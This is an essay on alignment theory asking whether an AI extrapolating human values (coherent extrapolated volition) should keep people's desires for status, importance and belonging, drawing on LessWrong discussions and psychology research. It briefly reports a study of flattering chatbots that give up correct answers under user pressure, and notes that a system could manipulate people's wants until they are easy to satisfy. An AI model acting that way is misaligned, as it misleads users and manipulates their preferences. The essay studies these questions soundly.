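# Should extrapolated human values include the desires for status, importance and company?

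## What does it mean to extrapolate someone's values?

Extrapolating a person's values means working out what they would want if they knew more, reasoned better and reflected more. This matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, because designers have to decide which wants a system should serve. What people say they want, what they choose and what they would want on reflection can all differ, and some proposals would have an AI act on the last of these. But people also want status, importance and company, often more than they admit, and one objection to these proposals is that the values people profess stand in for these social desires. Whether an extrapolation should keep the social desires, drop them or give them limited weight depends in part on what extrapolation involves.

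### Why not do as people ask?

King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses the story to show what is wrong with an AI that follows instructions to the letter. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. A traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have ruled that out if they had thought of it.

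An agent that understood the intention behind the words would avoid the layover, but it would still carry out intentions that rest on a mistake. Inferring what people want from what they do also has faults. Gabriel notes that people make choices that harm them out of ignorance or addiction. People who have had few opportunities may also want little because they have adapted to having little. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that measuring success by satisfied preferences would not distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want until they are easy to satisfy.

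Gabriel's next candidate is what a person would want if they were rational and informed. Extrapolation is an ambitious version of this idea. It is similar to full-information theories in philosophy, which base a person's good on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

### The diamond and the boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), begins with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B.

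Yudkowsky offers several descriptions of what went wrong. Fred is disappointed, and would have been happier with the other box. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and wanted box A only because he thought it was that box. If he had known the facts, he would have picked B. Box B is the better choice under all of these descriptions, which is a large part of why the case is easy. In other cases, they can favor different choices. For example, a man whose friends secretly despise him may be happy and feel no regret in a life he would have refused if he had known.

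Only a belief changes in Fred's case. The same is true of an example in Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change*. You have no preference between two lottery tickets until you learn which one is the winner, and then you want that one. *Preference Change* calls this new preference derived, because it follows from the information together with a preference you had all along, for a winning ticket, which it calls fundamental.

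The same distinction applies to values. A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something they want as a means to something else. Box A had only instrumental value for Fred. The diamond can count as a terminal value in the story, although a real person might want it only in order to sell it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky extended the example to all of humanity. He proposed that an AI act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. He describes it as what humanity would wish for if we "knew more" and "thought faster", if each of us had become more like the person we want to be, and if we "had grown up farther together".

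"Knew more" is the diamond case: replace the false belief and see what the person would choose.

Yudkowsky illustrates "thought faster" with someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week of thought, the person would find and prefer a simpler way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Here, thinking longer improves the plan without changing the goal, but it can also change the goal. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family but would give it up after a long talk about its effects.

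The proposal becomes less obvious with the phrase "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred now decides to kill Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI models a Fred with less hatred, finds that this Fred is horrified by the plan, and leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Arbital gives a milder example, in which a man campaigns against green shoes and believes he acts out of goodness. If he saw a printout of his own emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind.

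Both examples are directly relevant to the social desires, because in each one a respectable reason hides another motive, and the extrapolated values go against that motive. But most people would disown hatred or spite if they saw it in themselves, and it is much less clear that they would disown a wish for respect or friends.

In CEV, "had grown up farther together" means that the AI must model how people change one another's minds, rather than treat each person as if they made their decisions alone. Yudkowsky wants the model to include the social forces that make people kinder. Company is therefore part of the process by which people arrive at their values, but it may or may not be among the things they end up valuing.

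The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. Coherence depends on how strong and clear a wish is, as well as how many people share it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI must also check each desire with the person who has it, by asking "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" A yes is usually called endorsement, which means the person approves, on reflection, of having the desire and acting on it.

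Yudkowsky also measures how far an extrapolation is from the actual person. At short distance, you would readily agree with the result if someone explained it. At medium distance, you would need a long education before agreeing, and at long distance, your present self could not understand the result. He puts Fred's change of heart about Steve at medium distance. He would allow friends to extrapolate only short distances, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. He thinks different precautions apply to a machine that predicts much better than people do.

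CEV is meant for a very advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident they can align it, and Arbital advises against trying it on a first system. It still has critics. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV continues to define correctness as what humanity would want, so nobody can apply that standard without solving the whole extrapolation problem. *Positive Alignment* (2026) avoids assuming that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

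Developers already use something like the short-distance version. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals and accepts reliance on the model if the user would endorse it on reflection. It also warns the model against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

### What people say, what they do and what drives them

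A stated value is what a person sincerely says they care about. People can be sincere and still describe themselves too favorably. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) observes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers.

A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. Under the simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person likes X at least as much as Y if they choose X from a set that also contains Y. By this rule, Fred likes box A at least as much as box B. His case illustrates the standard complaint against the rule, which is that choices depend on what people believe their options will bring as well as on what they want.

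What people say they want can differ from how they respond, even when the facts are fairly plain. In an international survey of what people expect from AI, respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, then had about 400 people discuss policy or work on emails with one of four versions of the same chatbot. One version had instructions to put accuracy above agreement. When a simulated user pressed it to accept wrong answers on a test of truthfulness, its accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering one. People rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. These results don't establish that people do not really want the truth, because the survey respondents and the raters were different people, rating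 a chatbot is not quite the same as choosing one, and the raters may have minded how the chatbot disagreed more than its accuracy.

Sometimes what people say they want differs from what they choose because they have trouble putting their preferences into words, not because they have a hidden motive. Ellis and Huang had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. An AI given only a person's past choices predicted 74% of their later ones, and an AI given only the written instructions predicted 71%. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the past choices, so better instructions were possible but people had trouble writing them.

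A deep motive is a drive that shapes what a person wants and does, whether or not they know of it or approve of it. "Deep" describes the motive's place in the explanation of behaviour. Whether the motive is also the person's true value needs a separate argument. Strohmaier and Messerli give two ways to identify a fundamental preference. Either no other preference underlies it in the person's mind, or no other preference justifies it, so that a person pressed for reasons can only say that they like one thing more than another. They assume that the two overlap in a well-functioning mind, but call this assumption optimistic. The suspicion about social desires is that the two often do not overlap, and that people act because of one value but justify the act by another.

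Such a split could arise when someone pursues a proxy, which is something sought in place of another thing that it tends to bring or accompany. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) warns that once a proxy becomes the core objective, people tend to maximise it at the expense of the value behind it. It suggests, for example, that Darwin and Turing would never have got academic posts under the criteria universities now use to judge scientists.

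### Status, importance and belonging

The three social desires are easy to confuse. Status is how much respect or deference a person gets compared with others. Importance is mattering, or feeling that one matters, to other people or to something larger. Belonging is lasting, caring contact with other people. A celebrity can have a great deal of status without any close relationships, and a night nurse may matter enormously to her patients despite ranking low in the hospital.

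The differences among the three desires affect the arguments about extrapolating them. Status is a positional good, one whose worth to its holder depends on how much of it others have, so an AI could not give everyone high status. This is a serious difficulty for extrapolating the desire for status. The desire for belonging does not have this problem, since two people who become friends both gain. The three also have unequal standing in theories of well-being. Among the goods that widespread accounts of well-being include, Gabriel lists social relationships and a sense of self-worth, but not rank.

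### Ada's choice

Ada, a hypothetical malaria researcher, says she wants to save lives, and she means it. She has time for one of two projects. Project P would save 60 lives and bring her recognition of 9 out of 10, while Project Q would save 100 lives and bring her recognition of 2 out of 10. She chooses P.

If Ada had misread the estimates and thought P would save more people, she would be in Fred's position with the boxes, and would change her mind once she saw the right figures. If she read them correctly, her stated value favours Q, which is estimated to save 40 more lives, but her revealed preference is for P. Taken at face value, her choice means that seven points of recognition were worth more to her than those 40 lives.

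On a kinder reading, Ada may expect recognition to bring grants that will save more than 40 people later, in which case recognition is only an instrumental value. Or she may have learned to treat the esteem of her field as a sign of useful work, which it often is, and kept seeking esteem even when it was a misleading sign. Recognition may also have been her deep motive all along.

It is also not obvious which social desire "recognition" would satisfy. If Ada wants status, P is the better project. If she wants to actually matter, Q is better because 40 more people would owe her their lives, though with so little thanks she might feel it less. If she wants belonging, the scores are almost no help, because being applauded by strangers is different from having people who care about her over time.

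More knowledge may not change Ada's mind, because she already has the figures. Her choice depends largely on the person she wishes she were. If she saw a printout of her own emotions, she might be ashamed and switch to Q. She might equally say that nobody should ask her to work for years without thanks, and stay with P. She may want to save as many lives as she can, to be recognized for saving them, or both, in some proportion she has never had to state.

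## What is the objection that stated values stand in for social desires?

Ada may have chosen her malaria project for the recognition, whatever she says about saving lives. The objection extends this suspicion to people in general, and draws a conclusion about what an AI should do:

1. People desire status, importance and belonging.
2. These desires explain which causes and interests people take up.
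3. Whatever explains why a person has a goal is what that person really wants.
4. Therefore extrapolation, which aims to find what people really want, should output the social desires.

If the argument works, an AI that extrapolated Ada's values would look for the best way to win admiration for her, and would pursue malaria research only as long as that was the best way.

Hardly anyone would deny the first premise. The second is a claim about psychology, and its weaker version is that social desires explain which cause people pick. A wish for status might explain why Ada studies malaria rather than a disease that few journals publish on, without explaining why she wants to save lives. The argument needs the stronger version, that social desires also explain why people care at all.

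According to the third premise, whatever explains a desire is what the person really wants. As written, this is false. Somebody may want to speak Portuguese because their school taught it, but that doesn't mean they really want the school's timetable. The obvious fix is to restrict the premise to explanations that are themselves desires, so that if wanting status makes you want to do mathematics, status is what you really want. This version is more plausible, and a thought experiment tests it.

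### The two-part model

The thought experiment comes from *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai on the forum LessWrong. Dai describes a simple imaginary agent and challenges anyone who wants to extrapolate human preferences to say what their method would output for that agent.

The agent has two parts. The "master" represents the unconscious parts of a human mind, and its terminal values are health, sex, status and power. These never change, though its strategy for getting them does. The "slave" represents the conscious parts. It wants to feel pleasure, avoid pain and get whatever else the master has made it want.

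Only the conscious part can act, so the unconscious part has to work through it. The unconscious part can reward and punish it, for example with a burst of pleasure when the conscious part finds something tasty. It can also directly add or delete the conscious part's terminal values. The conscious part normally doesn't notice this happening. Pleasure and pain just seem to follow certain events, and its interests sometimes shift for no apparent reason.

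Suppose the agent could gain status as a mathematician. The unconscious part makes the conscious part obsessed with number theory, and the agent spends years on it out of what feels like pure fascination. Later, public life comes to offer more status and power than mathematics. The agent then has a revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time, and goes into politics and philanthropy. Dai had the philosopher Bertrand Russell in mind, and later added that he had come to feel a lot more empathy with people who make this turn.

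The agent resembles people in several ways. It wants pleasure but does not want to be wire-headed, which means having a machine stimulate its pleasure centres directly. It can't quite say why, but its unconscious part has given it this aversion because a wire-head has little chance of sex, status or power. It sincerely claims to love mathematics for its own sake, because the part that does the talking is unaware of the status-seeking. It seeks power for honestly altruistic reasons, but often loses the altruism once its power is secure. Agents of this kind can also care about things as different as abstract art, model trains and astronomy, which would otherwise be hard to explain.

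Other mechanisms could produce the same traits. One commenter on the post thought a status-seeker would be unlikely to choose mathematics, and another added that too few people gain status from it to explain all the talent that goes into it. The first commenter suggested that humans generally tend to become absorbed in whatever their society encourages, because people in different habitats have had to master very different skills, from digging to hunting whales. An interest in mathematics would then be a misfire of that tendency. Under this account, social encouragement still explains the interest, but no part of the mind is using mathematics to get anything.

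The model also covers only some of the social desires, since the unconscious part's list includes status but not importance or belonging. In *Whence unchangeable values*, a LessWrong discussion from February 2026, a participant who uses the model to explain human values puts approval from one's circle first on the list, which is closer to belonging. The participant concedes that this is hard to define, since a person's circle can change and the approval with it.

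### Whose preferences should count?

Dai sees three ways to extract preferences from the agent. One is to treat it as a single individual whose true terminal values are those of the unconscious part. The love of number theory is then merely instrumental. Dai compares the conscious part to a subroutine, a piece of a program that performs one task for the rest. A chess program may contain a routine that counts pieces, but counting pieces is not the program's real goal.

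This is the only one of his options that leads to the objection's conclusion, and the subroutine comparison restates the repaired third premise in engineering terms. But the number theorist, unlike a routine for counting pieces, could have an opinion about his own purpose, which weakens the comparison. A commenter asked what would happen if someone told the conscious part about the unconscious part and asked it what to do, and Dai answered that he didn't know. The answer matters a great deal for CEV because "if we knew more" is the first condition in Yudkowsky's description. On learning the truth, the number theorist might disown the status-seeking, as Fred disowned his hatred of Steve, or he might accept it because he had always rather liked being famous.

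Another option is to extract only the conscious part's preferences. One possible reason is that only conscious beings matter morally. Another is that the conscious part runs the agent from day to day and could in principle win, by writing an altruistic AI and switching it on before the unconscious part had time to delete its altruism. Dai worries that the conscious part's preferences are unstable. An AI that extracted them one year would fill the future with number theory, while one that extracted them a few years later would pursue philanthropy. It seems wrong to him that the outcome should depend so much on timing.

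A commenter replied that chance often determines what people want for its own sake, and that they still want it after reflecting on this. This seems right about where a value comes from. Romantic love is the clearest case, since a man who met his wife because he missed a train has no reason to love her less. But the reply doesn't deal with values that are about to change. Another commenter imagined someone siding with the conscious part of a young boy, who would then be stuck forever with a love of sweets and video games and a horror of girls. Most people are glad they outgrew such things, but one person in the thread said that for the child he had been, the change was a disaster close to death.

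The remaining option is a compromise between the two parts. Dai attributes this option to the economist Robin Hanson, whose writings inspired the post, but admits that he doesn't understand the rationale for it. Hanson later defended a compromise in the comments.

### Is anyone in charge?

Some readers doubted that the unconscious part exists, at least as an agent with goals. One proposed that evolution is the real master and the brain is the slave. Evolution shaped what people find painful, but it can't suspend pain in particular cases during someone's life. The commenter argued that torture wouldn't hurt if the mind contained a master that could withhold pain whenever this served its purposes. Another commenter described people as slaves whose masters are dead, still driven by pleasure and pain in directions that made more sense in their ancestors' world.

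If this is right, the objection is much weaker. Evolution has no desires, so the repaired third premise does not apply to it. The original premise does apply, but it absurdly implies that people really want descendants, since evolution explains the desire for status by its effect on reproduction. Isaac Newton, an example from the thread, had enormous status and no children, and it would be strange to say that he missed what he really wanted. People do still want status on this account, but that desire is one more product of evolution, like curiosity or affection, and there is no special reason to think that the other desires serve it.

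Dai answered that he had meant the unconscious mind, not evolution. He asked what keeps changing a person's interests without their awareness, and in such an apparently purposeful way, if the person has no master. The speed of these changes supports his answer. As the person who started the 2026 discussion points out, evolution can't make somebody who wants pizza for dinner suddenly want burgers. Likewise, if a mathematician turns to politics at fifty, the cause must lie in the mathematician's own life.

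But ordinary learning might explain the change without a second agent that has a plan, if theorems have stopped bringing praise and speeches have started to. A commenter called pjeby complained that the model explains one person by putting two smaller people inside, and thought it a mistake to draw moral conclusions from it. In pjeby's view, only the conscious part can want things in the abstract, so it is confused to ask which part's preferences are real.

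How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A good method of extrapolation ought to give a sensible answer even for an imaginary agent, so the challenge stands even if no human being works this way. But the objection is about human beings, so the model is useful there only to the extent that it resembles them.

### The conscious mind as a press office

In *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2010) tries to make the model more realistic. He puts the unconscious mind in control of actions as well as values, and compares the conscious mind to a public relations agency. People need friends and allies, who are drawn to compassion and honour. Most people are terrible liars, but a person who sincerely believes in their own fine principles doesn't have to lie.

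But if the principles never affected what the person did, other people would notice, and eventually the conscious mind would too. So the unconscious mind has to allow some good behaviour. A man in love with a woman who admires environmentalists may give money to the World Wildlife Fund. Whether he does depends on how much he wants to win her, how much the gift would impress her, and what it costs. Alexander uses this to explain akrasia, the failure to do what one believes one should, which the original model did not cover. People live up to their principles about as far as they must to convince others and themselves that they hold them.

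His best example is that he had recently crossed the street to avoid a beggar, which is odd whether you want to give the man money or keep it. The model's explanation is that refusing the beggar to his face would have made it harder for him to think of himself as compassionate, and crossing the street let him keep both his money and his good opinion of himself. Once he had worked this out, he thought he was unlikely to do it again.

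This counts against the objection, because finding the hidden motive strengthened the stated value. If this is typical, people who knew everything about their own motives would move towards the values they profess, and so would their extrapolated values. But it may not be typical, since somebody else might have concluded that they had never cared much about beggars.

Readers disagreed about how well the extended model fits. JanetK said that she had never felt divided in this way and thought the model was as wrong as Freud. BenP objected that, without a plausible account of how the two parts evolved, a theorist could give them whatever motives suited the data. Alexander replied that he had described the evolutionary pressures, which were that people would do badly if they could not signal good principles, and would convince nobody if they never acted on them.

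pjeby also made the criticism that bears most directly on the second premise, distinguishing at least four kinds of reward: status, affiliation, safety and stimulation. People often accept lower status to get one of the others. Babies will work at a foot pedal until they can control the mobile it moves above the crib, and it is hard to see what status they gain. Affiliation is close to belonging, so the objection can include it. Stimulation is harder to include, because the pleasure of mastering something is the most obvious rival explanation for an interest in number theory.

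Dai has since extended the suspicion from careers and hobbies to morality. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he calls morality and values "in large part a status game" and adds that people avoid saying so because admitting it would lower their status. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he writes that the vast majority of people are playing status games and don't care about working out what is right by careful philosophical reasoning.

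In the forum comment, he lists the status game among the obstacles to people reflecting well on their values, but he does not infer that an AI should give people status. Someone can therefore fully accept the second premise and still conclude, contrary to the objection, that an extrapolation should correct for social desires as it corrects for false beliefs. Choosing between these conclusions requires the third premise, or something to replace it, because the psychology is compatible with both.

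### The forager and the computer scientist

Another objection to CEV sounds similar to this one but undermines it. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by a LessWrong user called XiXiDu, compares a hunter-gatherer with a modern computer scientist. The hunter-gatherer wants to hunt well and become chief. The computer scientist wants to know whether a large random starting pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, could end with every cell off. The same hunter-gatherer might have grown up to be a vegetarian mathematician in other circumstances.

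It would be silly to say that the forager really wants to solve abstract problems without knowing it. XiXiDu concludes that "there is no set of values that a person 'really' wants". Circumstances largely determine people's values, so an AI that greatly increased what people knew would replace their values, not uncover them. If so, the forager does not really want status either, and the third premise refers to nothing.

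A defender of the status objection could read the example differently. The forager wants to be chief and the computer scientist perhaps wants to publish, but both may be seeking status. One commenter similarly argued that mathematicians have further reasons for their questions, such as the status that comes from publishing, so people's basic priorities need not change between feeding a tribe and proving theorems. But the commenter also said that mathematicians may simply find the puzzle interesting, and the example doesn't show which explanation is right.

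XiXiDu's conclusion also goes too far. As another commenter pointed out, if what a person wants depends on many circumstances, the facts about their values are complicated but still facts. XiXiDu also argues that knowledge destroys desires, just as nobody would watch a film they already knew, but plenty of people do, as several readers said. More importantly, the extrapolated person is giving advice, not choosing for themselves, and somebody who has seen a film can recommend it to a friend. Similarly, a wiser Ada who no longer needed recognition might still advise the present Ada to seek it.

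### What "proxy" can mean

People who say that a stated value is a proxy for status may mean any of three things. The simplest is that the person has chosen the value as a means to status. For example, a mathematician who wants promotion may knowingly pick a fashionable problem because it will help her get promoted. Here the third premise is correct. Promotion is her end, so an extrapolation should be based on her desire for promotion rather than her choice of problem, just as it was based on the desire for the diamond rather than the choice of box A. But if she is candid, she will say that she wants the promotion, so it is already among her stated values and CEV can handle her case without any theory of hidden motives.

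A stated value can also be the effect of a hidden cause. A desire for status produced the number theorist's passion for mathematics, but he never adopted mathematics as a means to anything, and his interest is in numbers. Similarly, a father who wants prestige for his family might fill the house with anatomy books, so that his daughter grows up wanting to heal the sick. His desire explains hers, but it would be odd to tell her that she really wants prestige. A defender of the objection will answer that the father and daughter are two people, whereas the parts of the agent belong to one. That is true, but it only brings back the question of whether to treat the agent as a whole, which we can't answer by identifying what caused the value.

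Finally, a stated value can be a substitute that the person would drop if they met the underlying need in another way. A lonely man who argues about politics online every night might stop within a month of making friends. The altruist who loses interest in other people's welfare once his power is secure also fits this pattern. These cases support the objection best because they show what the goal depended on. They also suggest testing whether a person would keep the goal once the need was met. If the number theorist became permanently famous and kept proving theorems in private, mathematics would not be a substitute for status, whatever first drew him to it.

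But even a value that stands in for a social desire may be worth keeping. The lonely man will probably look back on his nights of arguing without regret. But before the altruist took power, he would have been horrified to learn that he would forget the people he meant to help, and would have called it corruption. Afterwards he might not mind. An extrapolation that started from the man he was before would probably keep the altruism, and one that started from the man he became might leave it out.

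## How strong is the evidence that social desires drive what people do?

The objection's first two premises are about psychology, but they need different evidence, and the evidence for the first is much better. The first premise is that people desire status, importance and belonging. To support it, psychologists have to show that people want company and respect for more than the benefits these bring. The second is that these desires explain people's causes and interests. In Ada's case, this means that her concern for malaria patients depends on who admires her for it.

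### What makes a motive fundamental?

In *The Need to Belong*, Baumeister and Leary (1995) set nine conditions for calling a motive fundamental. The motive should operate in almost any circumstances, affect people's feelings and direct their thoughts. Frustrating it should cause harm, such as illness, that outlasts a bad mood. People should act to satisfy it and ease off once they have enough. It should be universal and not derive from another motive. It should also influence many kinds of behaviour and help explain patterns that historians and economists observe.

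In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reduce the conditions for a fundamental motive to four. It must have lasting effects on well-being and health, drive a wide range of behaviour aimed at its goal, be universal, and not derive from another motive. A child's desire for ice cream fails the last condition because it comes from hunger.

A motive that passes all these tests is basic, but other motives may be basic too. Self-determination theory, a prominent account of motivation, has three basic motives, and the need to relate to others is only one. So even if status and belonging both pass, curiosity or compassion might be equally basic.

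### Is belonging like hunger?

Baumeister and Leary argue that satisfying the need to belong takes frequent, pleasant contact within lasting, caring relationships. A series of friendly strangers would not be enough, and neither would a devoted brother who is never in touch. The evidence they review fits this fairly well. People form bonds easily and resist breaking them, and those without close ties tend to have worse health and adjustment. Baumeister and Leary also describe what would prove them wrong, such as many people living happy, healthy lives in isolation.

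Baumeister and Leary's article was very influential. Before it, social psychology had for decades concentrated on motives within the individual, such as self-esteem and consistency, according to Leary and Gabriel (2022) in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*. *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Baumeister and Leary's Seminal Paper* (Gabriel, 2020) describes how researchers have since extended the claim from close relationships to social connections of all kinds. The wider claim explains more but is harder to refute, because almost everyone has some social connection.

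Links between loneliness and poor health don't show that loneliness causes poor health, since illness can also make people lonely. An experiment can avoid this problem by isolating people on purpose. Tomova and colleagues (2020) did this with 40 healthy, sociable adults in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*. Each participant spent one day alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., without email, social media or fiction. On another day they went ten hours without food, and on a third they lived as usual. At the end of each day, researchers scanned their brains while they looked at pictures of their favourite social activities, their favourite foods and, for comparison, flowers.

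After the day alone, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than at the start. Their craving for company averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 80 for food after the fast, and it varied more from person to person.

The brain results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers looked at a part of the midbrain that responds when people crave food or drugs. When they defined this area by its anatomy, its response to social pictures was not significantly higher after isolation than after fasting. A difference appeared only in the parts of the midbrain that had responded most to novelty and reward in a separate task. Even there, compared with the ordinary day, isolation lowered the response to food but didn't significantly raise the response to social pictures. After isolation, people with a stronger midbrain response to social pictures reported more craving for company, but on only one of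 the two measures of craving.

As the researchers acknowledge, nobody in the experiment had to work or pay for company, so the results can't show how much people would give up for it. They do show that most people miss company within a day.

Baumeister and Leary suggested that belonging can be almost as compelling a need as food. Over a few hours, hunger seems clearly stronger. In a later experiment, *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, isolation made people lonelier and keener on company, but going without food had almost twice as large an effect on hunger. There is also some evidence, at least in animals, that the desire for company can be satisfied. In *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* (2025), mice sought more contact after a short isolation, especially at the beginning of the test, and then lost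 interest. They may have had enough company, although the other mouse may also have become familiar.

### Is status basic too?

Anderson and colleagues define status as the respect and deference that people freely give to someone who seems to have something useful to offer. In the studies they review, people watch closely for changes in status, prefer groups in which they rank higher, and react strongly to threats to their standing. People with more status in their friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods also report greater well-being, with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45, which is large for this kind of research. Surveys comparing people's incomes with their neighbours' show a similar pattern.

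One study followed business students into their first jobs after graduation. Those whose status rose in the move became happier, and those whose status fell became less happy. Tracking changes in the same people gives better evidence than comparing different people, because cheerful people may attract more respect.

The evidence that social desires are universal is broad, but it may not be about status. Tay and Diener surveyed more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that feeling respected predicted people's positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of any other need they measured. They measured respect by asking whether people felt that others treated them with respect, and whether they felt proud of something. Everyone in a village could answer yes to both questions, so the answers may reflect dignity, or a sense of mattering to others, more than rank. Psychologists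 have not always distinguished mattering from rank, and Abraham Maslow listed importance with reputation, prestige and recognition.

*Striving for superiority* reports an experiment with 226 people that is more clearly about rank. Participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone did.

The most serious doubt is whether the desire for status derives from the desire to be liked, as some psychologists, including Leary, have proposed. Anderson and colleagues reply that status predicts well-being even among people who feel equally accepted. They also cite an experiment in which participants imagined meeting someone of much higher or lower standing. This changed participants' well-being and how much status they felt they had, but not how accepted they felt.

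This is a good answer to the claim about belonging, but people could still want status for its other benefits. Anderson and colleagues point out that status brings influence, privileges and access to scarce resources, and they treat this as a reason to expect a widespread desire for status. It is equally a reason to expect people to want status as a means to these benefits. I therefore think the case for status as a fundamental motive is somewhat weaker than the case for belonging. The desire for status probably meets most of the conditions, but whether it derives from other motives is less settled.

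### Dominance and prestige

*Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) describes two routes to high rank, dominance and prestige. Dominant people use force and intimidation to make others afraid, while prestigious people win respect by sharing skill or knowledge. A manager whose staff obey him only because he can fire them has dominance without prestige.

Anderson and colleagues leave dominance out of their review because few scholars, if any, think people have a basic need to frighten others. The evidence that status is a basic motive is therefore about prestige. This matters for Dai's two-part model, in which the unconscious part wants power as well as status.

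Recent cross-cultural work also focuses on prestige. Tracy and Witkower (2026), in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, review research on the raised head and expanded posture that people adopt when they succeed. Judo athletes from 36 countries showed this display much more often after winning than after losing. So did athletes blind from birth, who can't have learned it by watching others. Among the Mayangna, a small-scale society in Nicaragua, people took the display as a sign of a leader whom others admire rather than one who gets their way by aggression. These findings suggest that people in very different societies recognise prestige, but they are only indirect evidence that people want it.

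Early work suggested that an expansive pose raises testosterone, but repeated attempts failed to reproduce the effect reliably, although people who pose this way report feeling more powerful. Researchers also disagree about how much dominance contributes to human hierarchies. The brain evidence is limited as well. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026) warns that almost no imaging study separates freely given deference from rank in general.

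Prestige is also an unreliable sign of usefulness. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (2019) found no relation between people's prestige or dominance and their knowledge of the task at hand.

### What do people do when nobody is watching?

Even if social desires are basic, they may have little to do with why people hold the values they profess. One test is to vary whether others can see a good deed. If people do less good in private, part of their motive in public was how they would look. Economists call this image motivation.

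In one such experiment, 161 Princeton undergraduates could raise money for charity by pressing two keys in turn for up to five minutes. Some worked for the American Red Cross, which most students on campus approved of, and others for the National Rifle Association, which most did not. Half the conditions were private. In the others, students had to tell everyone in the room afterwards how much they had raised.

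Students pressed an average of 822 pairs of keys in public and 548 in private for a cause they thought their fellow students approved of. An audience made no significant difference when the cause was unpopular, so the students were not just showing off their speed. When the experimenters also paid the students themselves, effort rose in private but not in public. A likely reason is that onlookers can't tell whether a paid volunteer is generous or greedy, so the payment spoils the good impression.

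The audience clearly mattered, but two thirds of the effort remained without it. Students working in private and without pay averaged 204 key presses for an unpopular cause and more than twice as many for a popular one. They apparently cared which charity got the money even when nobody would know. They may have wanted to think well of themselves, which privacy can't rule out, but wanting to be a decent person in one's own eyes is different from wanting status.

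Audiences usually have a smaller effect than this. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined results from 117 papers with 788,164 participants. The average correlation between being observed and behaving helpfully was 0.141, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in behaviour. The true effect could be larger, since people in a laboratory may suspect that someone is watching even in the private condition.

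The average also hides differences between people. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Social observation differentially affects prosocial learning of selfish and prosocial people*, cite recent findings that people already inclined to help do not respond to observation, at least in the tasks studied.

Research on moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, comes closer to testing whether good deeds are a substitute for approval. If people do good only to win approval, they should do less once they have enough of it. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was about half a standard deviation when others were watching and almost exactly zero when nobody was. Reputation seems to explain why people do less good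 in public after a good deed, but their good behaviour in private didn't decline in the same way.

### Giving to a stranger at the door

Some people give to charity because they want to, and others because refusing is unpleasant. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), DellaVigna, List and Malmendier sent fundraisers to 7,668 households near Chicago to tell these motives apart. One group of households got no warning. The day before the visit, a second group got a flyer on the door that gave the hour of the visit, and a third got a flyer with a box they could tick to refuse it. A warning should make people more likely to be home if they like giving, and less likely if they give under pressure.

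With no warning, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by about a tenth, and the flyer with the box reduced it by almost a quarter. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, but the flyer with the box cut the share of households that gave to a local children's hospital from 7% to about 5%, and to a less familiar charity from 5% to about 3%. Almost all of the fall was in gifts of $10 or less.

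People who disliked the visit but cared about the cause could have given by post or online, but only one household did. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that refusing a fundraiser for the hospital felt as bad as losing about $3.75, and that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the encounter.

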